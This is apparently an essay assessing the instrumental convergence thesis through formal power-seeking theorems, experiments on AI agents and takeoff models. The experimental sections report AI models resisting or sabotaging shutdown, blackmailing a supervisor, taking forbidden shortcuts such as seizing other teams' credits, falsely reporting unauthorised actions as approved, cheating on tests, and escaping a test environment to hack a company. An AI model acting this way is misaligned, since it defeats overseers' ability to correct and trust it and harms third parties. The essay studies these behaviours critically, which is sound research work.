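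Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a state that an agent can never leave. They prove that if the agent maximises its long-run average reward and could settle in several other states, avoiding shutdown is the better choice under most reward functions. They illustrate this with Pac-Man. A player about to meet a ghost can let the game end, or turn away and keep thousands of other futures open. Turning away is better under most reward functions, though hardly any resemble the game's real scoring.

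These theorems cover perfect play in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and trained systems rarely play perfectly. The paper's appendix includes an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. The most alarming claim, that such agents would accumulate resources at everyone else's expense, is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower others. They also note that shuffling gives every version of a reward function equal weight, whereas designers try to choose good ones. They think it may still be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

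In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the requirement that agents act optimally and proved similar results for any "retargetable" decision-maker (roughly, one that a change of settings can redirect from some outcomes to others). This includes anything that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes. The new theorems are closer to real systems, but they still count settings without weighting them by how likely training is to produce each one.

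### Which biases survive?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) disputes Bostrom's inference that if something would help achieve many different goals, machines are likely to pursue it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take, and he might well fail. Similarly, if a machine's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk.

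Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assumes, for the sake of argument, that her desires are chosen at random. The choice isn't biased towards any possible outcome, and how much she likes one outcome is independent of how much she likes any other. He proves that in any one-off choice, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one action to another as the reverse. This holds even if one of the actions would kill her or gain her a continent's worth of resources.

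The 3/4 figure in the shutdown example doesn't contradict this, because it came from the further choice that staying on made possible. For sequences of choices, Gallow does find that Sia tends to prefer actions that give her more choices later. Suppose each day she can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. On the first day she will probably wait, since the first prize is unlikely to be better than all the others.

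He also finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she will later choose between a and b, and a change of desires would make her choose a. If she keeps her desires, she will choose whichever she likes better. The three possible results are that she changes her desires and gets a, keeps them and gets a, or keeps them and gets b. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, the odds are two to one in favour of keeping her desires. This supports the category that Southan, Ward and Semler reject.

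The remaining bias is towards actions that leave less to chance. An action that could lead to almost any outcome has an expected value close to the average, so it is less likely to be the best of several. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia's three options have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being the best.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. The bias towards options that leave more choices later is not a bias towards survival, though it can look like one. In his counterexample, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing can lead to far more future choices, so if her desires are random, she would probably play.

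He also doubts that a preference for more choices would lead Sia to eliminate people. Other agents force new decisions on her, so she might face fewer choices in a world without them. Even if she were biased toward an action, she might still be unlikely to take it. For example, people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but any given person will almost certainly pick neither.

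Gallow shows that rationality alone doesn't make an agent seek power. However, he gives his imagined agent, Sia, random desires, so how much she wants a world with a billion paperclips has no bearing on how much she wants one with a billion and one. Bostrom worries about goals that have a pattern. If a machine always wants more of something, matter and energy will usually help, whatever that something is. But this defence needs evidence that real machines will have such open-ended goals, and Gallow asks for this kind of evidence about what future machines will want.

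### When does one option give more power?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to recover what is right in the thesis. He responds to Gallow and to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), a working paper on how much we can learn about existential risk from the theorems.

Tarsney models an agent's choices as a tree whose branches end in outcomes. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of probability distributions over those outcomes. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose situation X than situation Y if it could do everything in X that it could do in Y, and more. He assumes only that no outcome is favored in advance, that every pattern of preferences has some chance of occurring, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

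With a little idealisation, survival fits this definition, since a living agent could always do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. Gallow doesn't get this result for one-off choices, partly because he lets Sia care about which action led to an outcome, which means her options never contain one another.

If X extends the options available in Y in every direction, almost every agent with random goals will choose X. Money, energy or computing power might extend an agent's options in this way. Such an agent would even accept a small enough risk to reach X. Tarsney concedes that real options will rarely meet these conditions, because most choices rule something out. He therefore considers a looser definition, in which X only has to contain a relabelled copy of what Y offers, much as in the theorems about shuffled rewards. An agent with random goals is then at least as likely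 to choose X as Y, and more likely if the copy lies inside X's range without touching its edge.

Many pairs of situations still can't be compared, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power could rank them all and still predict what random agents choose. His proof works for three or more outcomes. With four outcomes, for example, the agent in one situation can eliminate any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another situation, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

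An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It will prefer to eliminate the bad outcome, for an expected value of 1, rather than boost a good one, for 5/6. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It will prefer to boost the good outcome, for 1/2, rather than eliminate a bad one, for 1/3. Predicting which situation agents will tend to choose therefore requires knowing something about what they want.

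An agent with absolute power avoids this difficulty because it can bring about any outcome with certainty, and nothing could serve its goals better. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so most agents that maximise expected utility would want it unless they expected to do very well without it or getting it required a very large sacrifice.

The thesis therefore predicts much more about the machine in Bostrom's central case, which has a real chance of a decisive strategic advantage, than about a machine with many strong rivals. Among such rivals, even the most powerful machine has no realistic chance of total control, and seeking more power may be very risky.

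### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- **Goal realization:** certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in an existential catastrophe.

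Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument that AI will destroy humanity has to show that AI would pursue its goals to the point of catastrophe, and evidence that power is useful doesn't establish that. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state can seek power without destroying every competitor, since it may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

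Thorstad calls one common informal case for catastrophic goal pursuit the argument from misalignment. It assumes that people will soon deploy many misaligned machines, whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view, and that these machines would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad objects that "misaligned" is too broad, since it would include a machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. A machine would pose this kind of threat only if it cared far too little about disempowering people, or wanted something else so badly that it outweighed the harm.

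One reason to expect some misalignment is that developers often reward a rough substitute for what they want. One agent, rewarded according to how few unwatered tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another reason is that goals can go wrong in new surroundings. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests when there were plenty of keys. Developers might miss worse goals than these, especially if the machine had a reason to hide them.

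Thorstad accepts all this but sees no evidence that the problem will become catastrophic. Many of the examples involve very simple systems, and he thinks capable ones that have learned from a wide range of situations will make fewer such mistakes. In a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

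That test is weak evidence. It shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but Dung's unmotivated professor of moral philosophy would pass it too. GPT-4o is also well behind the systems of late 2026, which often work on long tasks by themselves. Tests of how AI agents behave when shutdown would interfere with their work are more informative than a chatbot's answers about an imaginary case.

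Thorstad's criticism of the theorems is more persuasive. They concern whether an agent avoids shutdown, and avoiding shutdown doesn't show that it would try to disempower anyone. They also define power so broadly that an agent could seek it for a purpose such as saving the whales.

Thorstad then uses the theorems' own method of counting states to argue against them. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the machine can move around in forever but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it, which would give developers an easy way to make the machine harmless. But if a clever machine would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour in the original argument either.

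Thorstad also doubts that shuffling an agent's goals tells us anything about which goals it is likely to have. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If those two values were swapped, he would prefer to rob her, but he could not easily have turned out that way. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most shuffled versions of him would prefer a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. In the same way, most shuffled versions of a machine's goals could favour avoiding shutdown even if training rarely produced any of them.

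### What a defender can answer

A defender of Bostrom can give up the counting argument and still keep much of the thesis. Most goals people would bother to give a machine concern the outside world, such as curing a disease or running a business. A machine can't achieve such a goal by living in a dream world or by being shut down, so it has a reason to avoid both. This is close to Bostrom's original argument about survival. It still assumes something about what machines will want, but that assumption is much weaker than assuming they will be monstrous.

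Some defenders add that a superintelligence could acquire resources more easily than people can, so the drawbacks would deter it less. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is already making a claim about the machine's desires. This is a good answer for drawbacks such as guilt or boredom, but it works less well for delay and the risk of failure. Those matter to almost any agent with a goal in the future, and greater ability would often reduce them.

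Seeking power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the order without taking power from the others. People and machines would be in conflict if they wanted different things and neither would give way. A defender can reply that we should expect this from a badly misaligned machine, but that reply assumes the machine is misaligned.

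Thorstad's bank robbery example raises the same issue. He doesn't rob the bank because of his other values, and a machine without such values would have no similar reason to hold back. A little concern for people might not be enough either. Someone who cares slightly about strangers may refuse to harm them for a small gain but agree to do it for an enormous one, and a machine close to absolute power could gain almost everything it wants. The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle how much concern for people training can reliably produce, which is an empirical question.

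Tarsney thinks it is unclear whether reliable alignment will be hard. He adds that even a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Such a chance is a good reason to take precautions, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

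## Do tests of AI systems support Bostrom's predictions about their behaviour?

Bostrom's critics and defenders both need evidence about the goals and behaviour of trained machines. When he wrote, few machines were worth observing. Companies now sell language models as agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. Researchers can put an agent in a mock workplace, give it a reason to resist shutdown or take something it has no right to, and count how often it does so.

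A result supports the instrumental convergence thesis only if it meets three conditions. The behaviour has to serve one of the instrumental goals Bostrom lists, such as survival, acquiring resources or keeping the same final goals. It has to arise without instruction, because an agent that seizes a server on request shows only that it is able to do so. It should also appear in agents with different final goals, since behaviour seen in one task may be specific to that task. The last condition is the hardest to test because nobody can look up a language model's final goals. Researchers usually give the model several tasks instead and treat each task as its goal.

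### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines what he considers the most comprehensive study of shutdown resistance so far. In that study, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, a message warned that using the command again would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

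In that version, the models had no instruction to allow the shutdown. When Schlatter's team added one, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when it was told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment with clearer instructions, which said that shutdown took priority and told the models how to comply. Resistance disappeared across 1,000 runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro and hundreds more with o3 and o4-mini. The models still didn't resist when told that a newer system would replace them. The most informative part of the experiment was a control in which the shutdown request came after the models had handed in their answers, and they complied every time. A model that valued its own survival would have as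 much reason to resist after the maths as during it, but these models resisted only when shutdown would have left a job unfinished.

Some newer models still resist shutdown. In November 2026 Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing, published an audit of DeepSeek V4 Pro that DeepSeek had paid for. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* that the model interfered with its shutdown in 40% of the relevant tests when it had no added guardrails. Concordia's researchers stress that these were scripted tests, not live use.

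A milder case happened in live use at OpenAI. An internal model working as a researcher's assistant learned from a Slack conversation that a system update would shut down its instance. According to 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model considered arranging to restart itself but dropped the idea. It wrote handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key, then used the key to complete the move to the new system. A conscientious human assistant might have done much the same. OpenAI's Marcus Williams said this wasn't misalignment, but added that a model that prepares for its own shutdown could make other incidents more serious.

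### A forbidden shortcut at work

The maths experiment covers one behaviour in one odd situation. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests agents on seven jobs that a company might give them, such as keeping a cloud service within budget or finishing an analysis on a machine that is about to shut down. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team or interfering with the shutdown. The prompt didn't mention the shortcut, so the agent had to find it among the files and tools.

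The researchers ran ten models three times on each of eight versions of each job, for 1,680 runs in all. A program checked what had changed on the computer, so the count doesn't rely on the agents' accounts. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), including two that the researchers added by hand. The table gives the count for each version out of 210 runs, calculated from the differences that the researchers report.

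| Version of the job | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: rules forbid the shortcut, official route works | 4 (1.9%) |
| Baseline plus monitoring | 6 (2.9%) |
| Vague rules | 14 (6.7%) |
| Critical stakes | 4 (1.9%) |
| Critical stakes plus existential framing | 3 (1.4%) |
| Rules permit the shortcut, and it helps | 17 (8.1%) |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 (0.5%) |
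| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the official route fails | 37 (17.6%) |

The shortcut's usefulness clearly affected whether agents took it. When the rules permitted it, they took it 17 times if it helped with the job and once if it didn't. They took it most often when nothing else would finish the job, but even then they did not take it in 173 of 210 runs. More dramatic stakes made almost no difference to how often they took it.

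Of the 86 cases behind the 5.1% figure, 18 came from versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so the figure is not a rate of disobedience. The rate also varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each. The behaviour appeared in all seven jobs, but three of them accounted for 73 of the 86 cases.

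Other AI models then reviewed the logs and confirmed 83 cases as shortcuts taken to complete the job. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first. In one budget job, two agents had done everything the rules allowed and were still 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. Some agents also gave false reports, and one described an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against users. They also ran a small follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three worst jobs. With the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report the obstacle cut this to 4 of 18.

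Mia Hopman, Jannes Elstner and colleagues tested for a narrower behaviour, scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that nobody gave the agent. They built four realistic settings in which an agent could preserve itself, gain resources or protect its goals. The rate of scheming was close to zero, and the highest was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Prompts that the researchers designed to encourage independence and goal-directedness could produce high rates, but wording from real products rarely did.

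*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) tested whether AI agents would harm another agent to survive. In one simulation, two agents were running out of energy, and either could attack the other to take what it had. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked under either prompt. GPT-4o's percentages fit five out of six trials and one out of six, so the experiment shows that such an attack can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is.

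### Cheating and seeking power

The broadest recent comparison of models is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The AI security company launched it in December 2026. It covers 20 models and averages each one's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each variant of a scenario runs five times. Rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

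Cheating here means fooling the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

That agent did some damage, but it gained nothing that would help it pursue a different goal later. Power in Bostrom's sense, such as money, computing capacity or protection from shutdown, would help with other goals. An AI system can cheat without seeking such power, so counting every case of cheating as power-seeking would exaggerate the support for Bostrom's predictions.

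The two can overlap, though, when cheating requires access to something valuable. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They gained unauthorised access in pursuit of a modest goal, a good score.

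Gray Swan's results count against the idea that greater ability by itself makes agents misbehave. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, though it is among the strongest public models, and the seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Rates also vary widely among models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Training probably explains much of the variation.

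A low score on a test for cheating doesn't prove that a model has good goals. A more capable agent can often complete a task honestly where a weaker one would get stuck, so it has less need to cheat. Tests can also miss cheating, which is why the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute treats its figures as lower bounds. The figures come from an automated monitor that looks for cheating in tests where nobody prompted the models to cheat.

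### Why do the models do it?

Conflicting instructions best explain the maths results. The researchers had told the models both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and the models stopped resisting once they knew which instruction took priority. This explanation works less well for *Instrumental Choices*. In 69 of the 83 confirmed cases, the agent had opened the relevant policy or a document stating the limits before it took the shortcut, although opening a document doesn't prove that the agent understood the rule.

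Models may also be imitating their training data, which contains many stories about machines that fight for survival and even more about people who do. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers found models acting to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might have learned this from human data, since people protect their loved ones and even strangers.

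Imitation is especially plausible when a test resembles fiction. In an Anthropic experiment that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Blackmail would be a predictable next step in a thriller with this plot. The budget job seems less like a familiar story, and if dramatic cues were driving the behaviour there, raising the stakes should have had more effect.

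Agents copy one another. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated. On a new problem with no record of other agents' work, 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat did it again, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because a third of agents cheated in the first round, when there was no teammate's work to copy and they knew only that the system would accept anything that passed the visible tests.

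Another explanation is that training causes this behaviour. Developers use reinforcement learning to reward models for finishing tasks, and a model that has learned to put finishing above everything else might treat rules and shutdown as obstacles. If so, more of this training should produce more of the behaviour. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this by giving the same 76 prompts to 16 copies of OLMo-3 that its developers had released from different stages of its training. Another AI model judged whether each answer contained reasoning about matters such as avoiding shutdown or hiding bad behaviour.

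The share of such answers was 25.0% before preference training and reinforcement learning, peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, and ended at 11.8%. The exact size of the peak is doubtful because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at that point, but the fall at the end is clearer. The test also measures a model's written answers rather than its actions.

A model rewarded for correct answers to maths and coding problems may have little use for power. The effect of training probably depends on what the reward encourages. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

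These explanations are compatible with instrumental reasoning. Training can lead a model to treat its task as a goal, and unclear instructions can leave it unsure whether anything matters more. Avoiding shutdown then helps it finish the task. Researchers disagree about how worrying this is. Some find it reassuring, because a goal that comes from a prompt can be overridden by another sentence in the prompt. Others reply that Bostrom never assumed an AI would value survival for its own sake, and that an agent that found a reason to stay on in every new job would behave much like his paperclip maximiser. They are right about what Bostrom predicted, but the reassurance is also reasonable as long as models give clear instructions priority over their tasks, as most did in the maths experiment.

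### From shutdown tests to catastrophe

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad sets out what he calls the Empirical Argument:

1. Some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably do so too.
3. Without substantial intervention, some of them will probably resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

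He expects few people to dispute the first two claims, but he argues that the evidence for them gives little support to the third. He offers four reasons based on the maths study. The models faced no choice that would cause significant harm. The evidence came from one study of one task. Once the researchers had told the models to comply, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. Clearer instructions removed the resistance in the models that DeepMind tested.

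The complaint about relying on a single task is now somewhat weaker, because *Instrumental Choices* found related behaviour in seven jobs, though at much lower rates. Blaming Grok 4 also slightly understates the other models' resistance. GPT-5 and o3 resisted about nine times in ten without an instruction not to, and developers won't foresee every situation that needs one. But Thorstad's point about harm stands, because none of these experiments shows that a model that ignores a shutdown warning to finish some maths would also resist if people's lives depended on its shutting down.

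A defender of the argument can reply that a model's actions matter more than its motives. A model that resists shutdown because it has read many stories about robots that do is still resisting shutdown. As far as anyone knows, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no lasting wish for power, but they still broke in. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports a similar worry that cheating will have worse consequences where more is at stake.

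This is a good reason to take imitated behaviour seriously, but it doesn't fully support the third claim. An agent acting out a story may stop when events depart from the plot, or when someone tells it that this is only a game, whereas an agent with a goal will look for another route when the first one fails. Permanently disempowering humanity would presumably take such persistence, so the cause of the behaviour affects how far it is likely to go. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes studying motives more directly, by looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions about its own survival.

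### How much of Bostrom's prediction survives?

The experiments support the modest core of the thesis, that agents sometimes resist shutdown or take resources without being told to, because this helps with whatever task they have. The best evidence is the difference in how agents treat useful and useless shortcuts, because instrumental reasoning predicts this difference and the other explanations don't obviously do so.

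The tests weaken the stronger claim that capable agents will usually behave this way. Most agents in realistic settings did not, and a plain instruction often stopped those that did. Some of the most capable models also had the lowest rates of this behaviour. Omohundro allowed for deliberate countermeasures, and developers do try to train such behaviour out, apparently with some success in today's systems.

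Much of what Bostrom predicted remains untested. These experiments provide little evidence about whether agents protect their final goals, and almost none about whether they would try to make themselves smarter or develop new technology. The tasks were short, and none gave an agent a realistic chance of overpowering anyone. Tarsney's analysis suggests that the incentive to seek power is strongest for an agent that could gain nearly all of it, and nobody can safely test that case.

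Bostrom would also expect good behaviour in a test from a machine that was waiting for a better opportunity, a possibility he calls the treacherous turn. Some models show faint signs of knowing when they are in a test. In *Instrumental Choices*, reviewers found 11 runs in which the agent clearly recognised or suspected a test, and the agent behaved well in ten of them. One Gemini agent wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." Eleven runs out of 1,680 are too few to explain the low overall rate of bad behaviour, although agents may have had suspicions that they didn't write down. Bostrom's defenders can't count good behaviour as evidence for his view either, because a machine with good goals would also behave well.

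## Could one AI project outgrow the rest of the world?

The machine in Bostrom's central case has no rival strong enough to restrain it. Whether such a machine could exist depends on how quickly AI improves and how quickly each improvement spreads to competitors. Bostrom thinks one project could go from roughly human level to superintelligence before anyone else catches up. Hanson has disputed this since 2008. He does accept that machines may eventually do almost all mental work better than people, and that the whole economy could then grow much faster.

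### Bostrom's takeoff equation

Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Governments would have time to pass laws and negotiate treaties during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one people would have to rely on whatever they had already prepared.

He models the speed with one equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

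Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into making a system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

At first, people do nearly all the work of improving an AI system. As the system becomes more capable, it can do some of this work itself. Eventually it reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. From then on, each gain in intelligence increases the effort that goes into the next one.

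Most tools are far from crossover, even if their makers use them every day. Katja Grace gives an example in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes for a reading group on the book. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its time, so its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. A product would have to help with almost everything its makers do before this feedback became noticeable.

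### Three growth curves

Suppose a system has passed the crossover and does all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence. Its growth then depends entirely on how recalcitrance changes. In the equations, I is intelligence, I₀ is its starting level, t is time and k is a constant.

If recalcitrance stays constant, dI/dt = kI, so I = I₀e^(kt). Growth is then exponential, and every doubling takes the same time.

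If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, a system that is twice as smart is half as hard to improve. Then dI/dt = kI², and the solution is I = I₀/(1 − kI₀t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kI₀), so intelligence grows without limit in a finite time. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. No real system could reach infinity, so growth would accelerate until something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of hardware, stopped it.

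If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, a system that is twice as smart is twice as good at improving itself but also twice as hard to improve. The two effects cancel, so dI/dt = k and I = I₀ + kt. Intelligence grows linearly, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

The table sets human level at 1 and chooses k so that all three systems start at the same speed.

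| Months after human level | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance | Rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2.12 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 11 | 2.50 | 12 | 1.92 |
| 12 | 2.72 | no finite value | 2 |

All three systems use all their intelligence to improve themselves, but only one undergoes an intelligence explosion. So self-improvement alone is not enough for a fast takeoff, and Bostrom also needs a reason to think recalcitrance will stay low.

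The equation can't supply that reason. As Grace notes, it is true by definition, because recalcitrance is whatever relates effort to progress. The shape of the curves also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Intelligence has no known natural unit, and growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on a logarithmic one.

### Would AI be easy to improve?

Bostrom thinks recalcitrance is high for several other routes to greater intelligence. Better diet and public health soon bring diminishing returns, and people already put enormous effort into improving organisations for small yearly gains. He thinks AI could be different. Researchers might lack only one key insight, and progress would jump when they found it. A machine that had just learned to read well could absorb the whole internet, and its owners could make it far more powerful by buying more computers. Its success would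 attract money and talent, and later the machine would help improve itself. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one.

Grace found Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance weak. She accepts that a last key insight is conceivable, but says that this rarely happens on a large scale and that the same could be said of any technology. Two of Bostrom's other points about AI algorithms explain how people might mistake low recalcitrance for high, but they don't show that it is low.

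She was also puzzled by the idea that a machine would reach human level and only then read the internet. She thought its makers would surely have given it that text, and bought the extra hardware, on the way to human level. She has turned out to be right. Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text from the start, and they already run them on as many chips as they can get. These easy gains helped AI reach its present level, so they are not left over to be used all at once later.

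A member of the reading group replied with the good point that a machine might already be faster and better read than any person while still reasoning poorly. If its reasoning then reached human quality, the machine as a whole would immediately be well beyond human ability. This could make the last step look sudden even if nobody had left easy gains unused.

Grace also complains that Bostrom gives no numbers for how much optimization power would grow or how far away the crossover is. Interest in a technology often rises without making one project a match for the rest of the world. She doubted the effect of extra funding because of renewable energy, where government spending jumped around 1980 after an oil crisis but measures of technical progress barely responded.

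In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues more broadly that growth would have to keep accelerating through many rounds of self-improvement, whereas research usually gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. Economists have estimated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. One slow step, such as running experiments or building factories, can also hold back the whole process, however quickly the other steps improve. Thorstad adds that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance, for example at chess.

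These are good reasons to doubt an explosion that continues for many orders of magnitude, but weaker reasons to doubt a short one. Machines might need only a few rounds of improvement to overpower their rivals, and recalcitrance could start rising only after that.

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence expects intelligence to run into a different kind of limit. Intelligent decisions depend on predictions, and small errors in a prediction grow as it reaches further into the future. In a complicated world, looking a little further ahead can take exponentially more computation, so making a mind run faster soon stops helping. He compares this to machine tools, which can make better machine tools and long ago became more precise than human hands, but never became infinitely precise.

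Lawrence's argument counts against the idea that a machine could plan a takeover in detail years ahead. But he thinks the limit on intelligence is probably well above the human level, and a machine doesn't need perfect foresight to beat people with less foresight. His argument therefore supports a ceiling on superintelligence, but not any particular speed of takeoff.

### From a head start to world domination

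Bostrom judges whether a fast takeoff would give one project dominant power by comparing how long the takeoff lasts with how far ahead the leader is. Countries built their first nuclear weapons and large rockets years or decades apart, and he uses these gaps as a rough guide to the gaps between AI projects. If the takeoff lasts a week and the nearest rival is a year behind, the leader will complete its takeoff before the rival's begins.

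The leader could then have a decisive strategic advantage, and if it used this to stop its competitors from catching up, it would become a singleton. Bostrom thinks this is likely after a fast takeoff unless projects have joined forces beforehand. He expects several powers to survive after a slow takeoff, and thinks a moderate one could go either way.

Whether a small lead becomes decisive depends partly on the shape of the growth curve. Suppose two identical projects, one a month behind the other, grow as in the table. With constant recalcitrance, the leader stays about 9% ahead. With falling recalcitrance, it also begins about 9% ahead, but it is twice as capable as its rival after 11 months and 11 times as capable three days before the end of the year. With rising recalcitrance, its relative lead shrinks. Even fast exponential growth therefore doesn't widen a project's relative lead if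 its rivals grow at the same rate. To widen it, the leader has to accelerate sharply or grow faster than everyone else.

### Hanson: no project is an island

Hanson objects that one project would be very unlikely to grow so much faster than everyone else. He thinks "intelligence" is just a name for ability averaged over many mental tasks. Brains do these tasks by combining many specialised parts, which evolution has refined, and software works similarly. A system that was much better at innovation in general would therefore need much better versions of thousands of parts. A project the size of those that built nuclear weapons could not invent that much by itself.

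The rest of the world is also trying to innovate. A team that improves a piece of software usually sells the result, and others build on it. An AI project that sold its improvements would help its rivals, but keeping them secret would mean giving up the income it needed to grow. If better software makes it easier to write still better software, that feedback would be nearly as strong outside the project.

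A project that starts with one ten-thousandth of the world's capacity has to double about 13 more times than the world does to match it. If the project doubles every month and the world every 15 years, this takes a little over 13 months. If the whole world has similar AI and also doubles every month, the project never catches up. Hanson expects the second case to be much closer to the truth. His em economy also fits that case, because many competing firms and cities share its growth.

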